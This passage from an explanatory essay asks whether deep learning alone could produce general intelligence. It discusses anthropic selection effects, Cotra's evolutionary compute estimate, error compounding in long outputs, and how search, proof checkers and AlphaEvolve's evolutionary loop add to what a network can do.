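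Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raise a different problem in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Every intelligent observer will live on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rarely that happens. Suppose there are $10^{20}$ suitable planets. About $10^{17}$ of them will have observers if intelligence evolves on one planet in a thousand, and about 100,000 will if it evolves on one in $10^{15}$. Observers will find that it evolved on their own planet in both cases, so their existence may be weak evidence about the odds.

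The objection depends on how observers should reason about their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom also discuss a rule that favours hypotheses in proportion to how many observers would exist if they were true. By that rule, our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Philosophers disagree about which rule is right.

This selection effect applies less to crows and octopuses than to our own ancestors, because humans could exist even if crows and octopuses had never become intelligent. Their abilities suggest that evolution can repeatedly produce considerable intelligence once animals have nervous systems. They are weaker evidence about how hard it was to evolve nervous systems, or to get from an ape's intelligence to a human's.

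Even a very rare success shows that something is possible, so the selection effect weakens only the inference that it is likely or practical. If intelligence evolves on one planet in a million, a programmer who imitated evolution blindly might have to repeat a planet's whole history about a million times.

Even one repetition would be extremely expensive. Ajeya Cotra estimated in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) that the nervous systems of our ancestors' populations had performed about $10^{41}$ operations in total. The estimate assumes a typical population of about $10^{21}$ tiny animals, each performing about 10,000 operations a second, over roughly a billion years:

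$$10^{21} \times 10^{4} \times (3 \times 10^{16}\ \text{seconds}) \approx 3 \times 10^{41}$$

Every number here is very uncertain, and the calculation leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, one of the largest runs of 2025, used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. Cotra's figure is 200 trillion times larger.

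Developers do not need to repeat evolution, however, because backpropagation and human writing give them the shortcuts described earlier. Today's models already prove difficult theorems, and training them took a minute fraction of the computation in Cotra's estimate. The amount of computation evolution used is therefore a poor estimate of how much AI needs.

Evolution produced general intelligence, which shows that an optimization process can do so. This is stronger evidence about training processes that closely copy evolution, but those processes are also less practical to run because they need more computation. Training on human text by gradient descent is practical largely because it works so differently from evolution, so evolution's success is weaker evidence of how far gradient descent can go.

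### What "alone" includes

The answer also depends on what counts as deep learning alone. In the table below, AlphaGo Zero is a program that plays Go, and AlphaEvolve is a system for improving computer programs. Both are from Google DeepMind.

| System | What it uses outside the network | Deep learning alone? |
|---|---|---|
| A network that answers directly | Nothing | Yes |
| A network that reasons at length | Nothing | Yes |
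| AlphaGo Zero | A search through possible moves | No |
| Agents with a proof checker | A checker, and software that coordinates the agents | No |
| AlphaEvolve | Scoring programs and an evolutionary loop | No |

A model that reasons at length writes out intermediate steps and reads them back before answering. This lets it do much more computation, but the same network produces every step, so it still counts as deep learning alone.

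Goldfeder and colleagues repeat LeCun's argument that errors make long outputs unreliable. If each token has a probability $e$ of being wrong, the probability that $n$ tokens are all right is

$$(1-e)^n$$

With an error rate of 0.1%, the probability is 37% after 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% after 10,000. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. A model that corrects 99% of its errors before they do harm would have about a 90% chance of producing 10,000 tokens without a harmful error. Long reasoning can therefore succeed, but models need to correct their own errors.

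A network that works without outside help may still have needed a lot of it during training, because developers often use automatic checkers to reward correct reasoning. This makes it harder to say whether the network counts as deep learning alone. But every loss function comes from outside the network, just as an animal's surroundings determine whether it survives. If outside feedback during training disqualified a system, no trained network would count as deep learning alone.

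AlphaGo Zero (2017) shows how much search can add. It learned Go by playing against itself and reached a rating of 5,185 on Elo, a scale for ranking players, with search but only 3,055 without it. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full system. Search also helped train the network. Marcus used the related program AlphaZero to argue that such systems succeed partly because of structure people built into them.

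LeCun's planned systems could count as deep learning alone or not, depending on how they choose actions. A network that predicts the results of actions is deep learning alone, but separate software that tries out many actions in that network and picks the best adds a search. Goldfeder and colleagues value world models largely because they make such planning possible.

A proof checker adds reliability in a different way. If each attempt at a proof has a one in 1,000 chance of being correct, the chance that at least one of 5,000 independent attempts is correct is

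$$1 - 0.999^{5000} \approx 99.3\%$$

Without a checker, someone would have to find the correct proofs among thousands of wrong ones. The checker applies fixed rules of logic and cannot come up with a proof, so the ideas still come from the network. This arrangement does not show what the network could do reliably by itself. Human mathematicians also rely on paper, colleagues and referees, and they too would be less capable without such help.

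AlphaEvolve combines gradient descent with evolution more directly. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe how it works in *AlphaEvolve*:

1. A user supplies a starting program and a way to score it automatically.
2. A language model reads some earlier programs and their scores, then proposes a change.
3. The system runs the new program and scores it.
4. An evolutionary algorithm keeps promising programs, including some varied ones, and uses them as the starting point for further changes.

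AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The ordinary method takes 64, and applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. The researchers also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution for about 75% of them and improved on it for about 20%.

The language model makes the variation in AlphaEvolve far less random than biological mutation, because it can use what it has learned about programming and mathematics. But when the researchers removed the evolutionary loop and repeatedly asked the model to improve the original program, the system did worse on both tasks they tested. It also did worse when it used only a small language model. These results suggest that a trained network and evolutionary selection can each supply something the other lacks. AlphaEvolve also needs people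 to choose a problem and provide a reliable way to score solutions, which many open-ended questions don't have.
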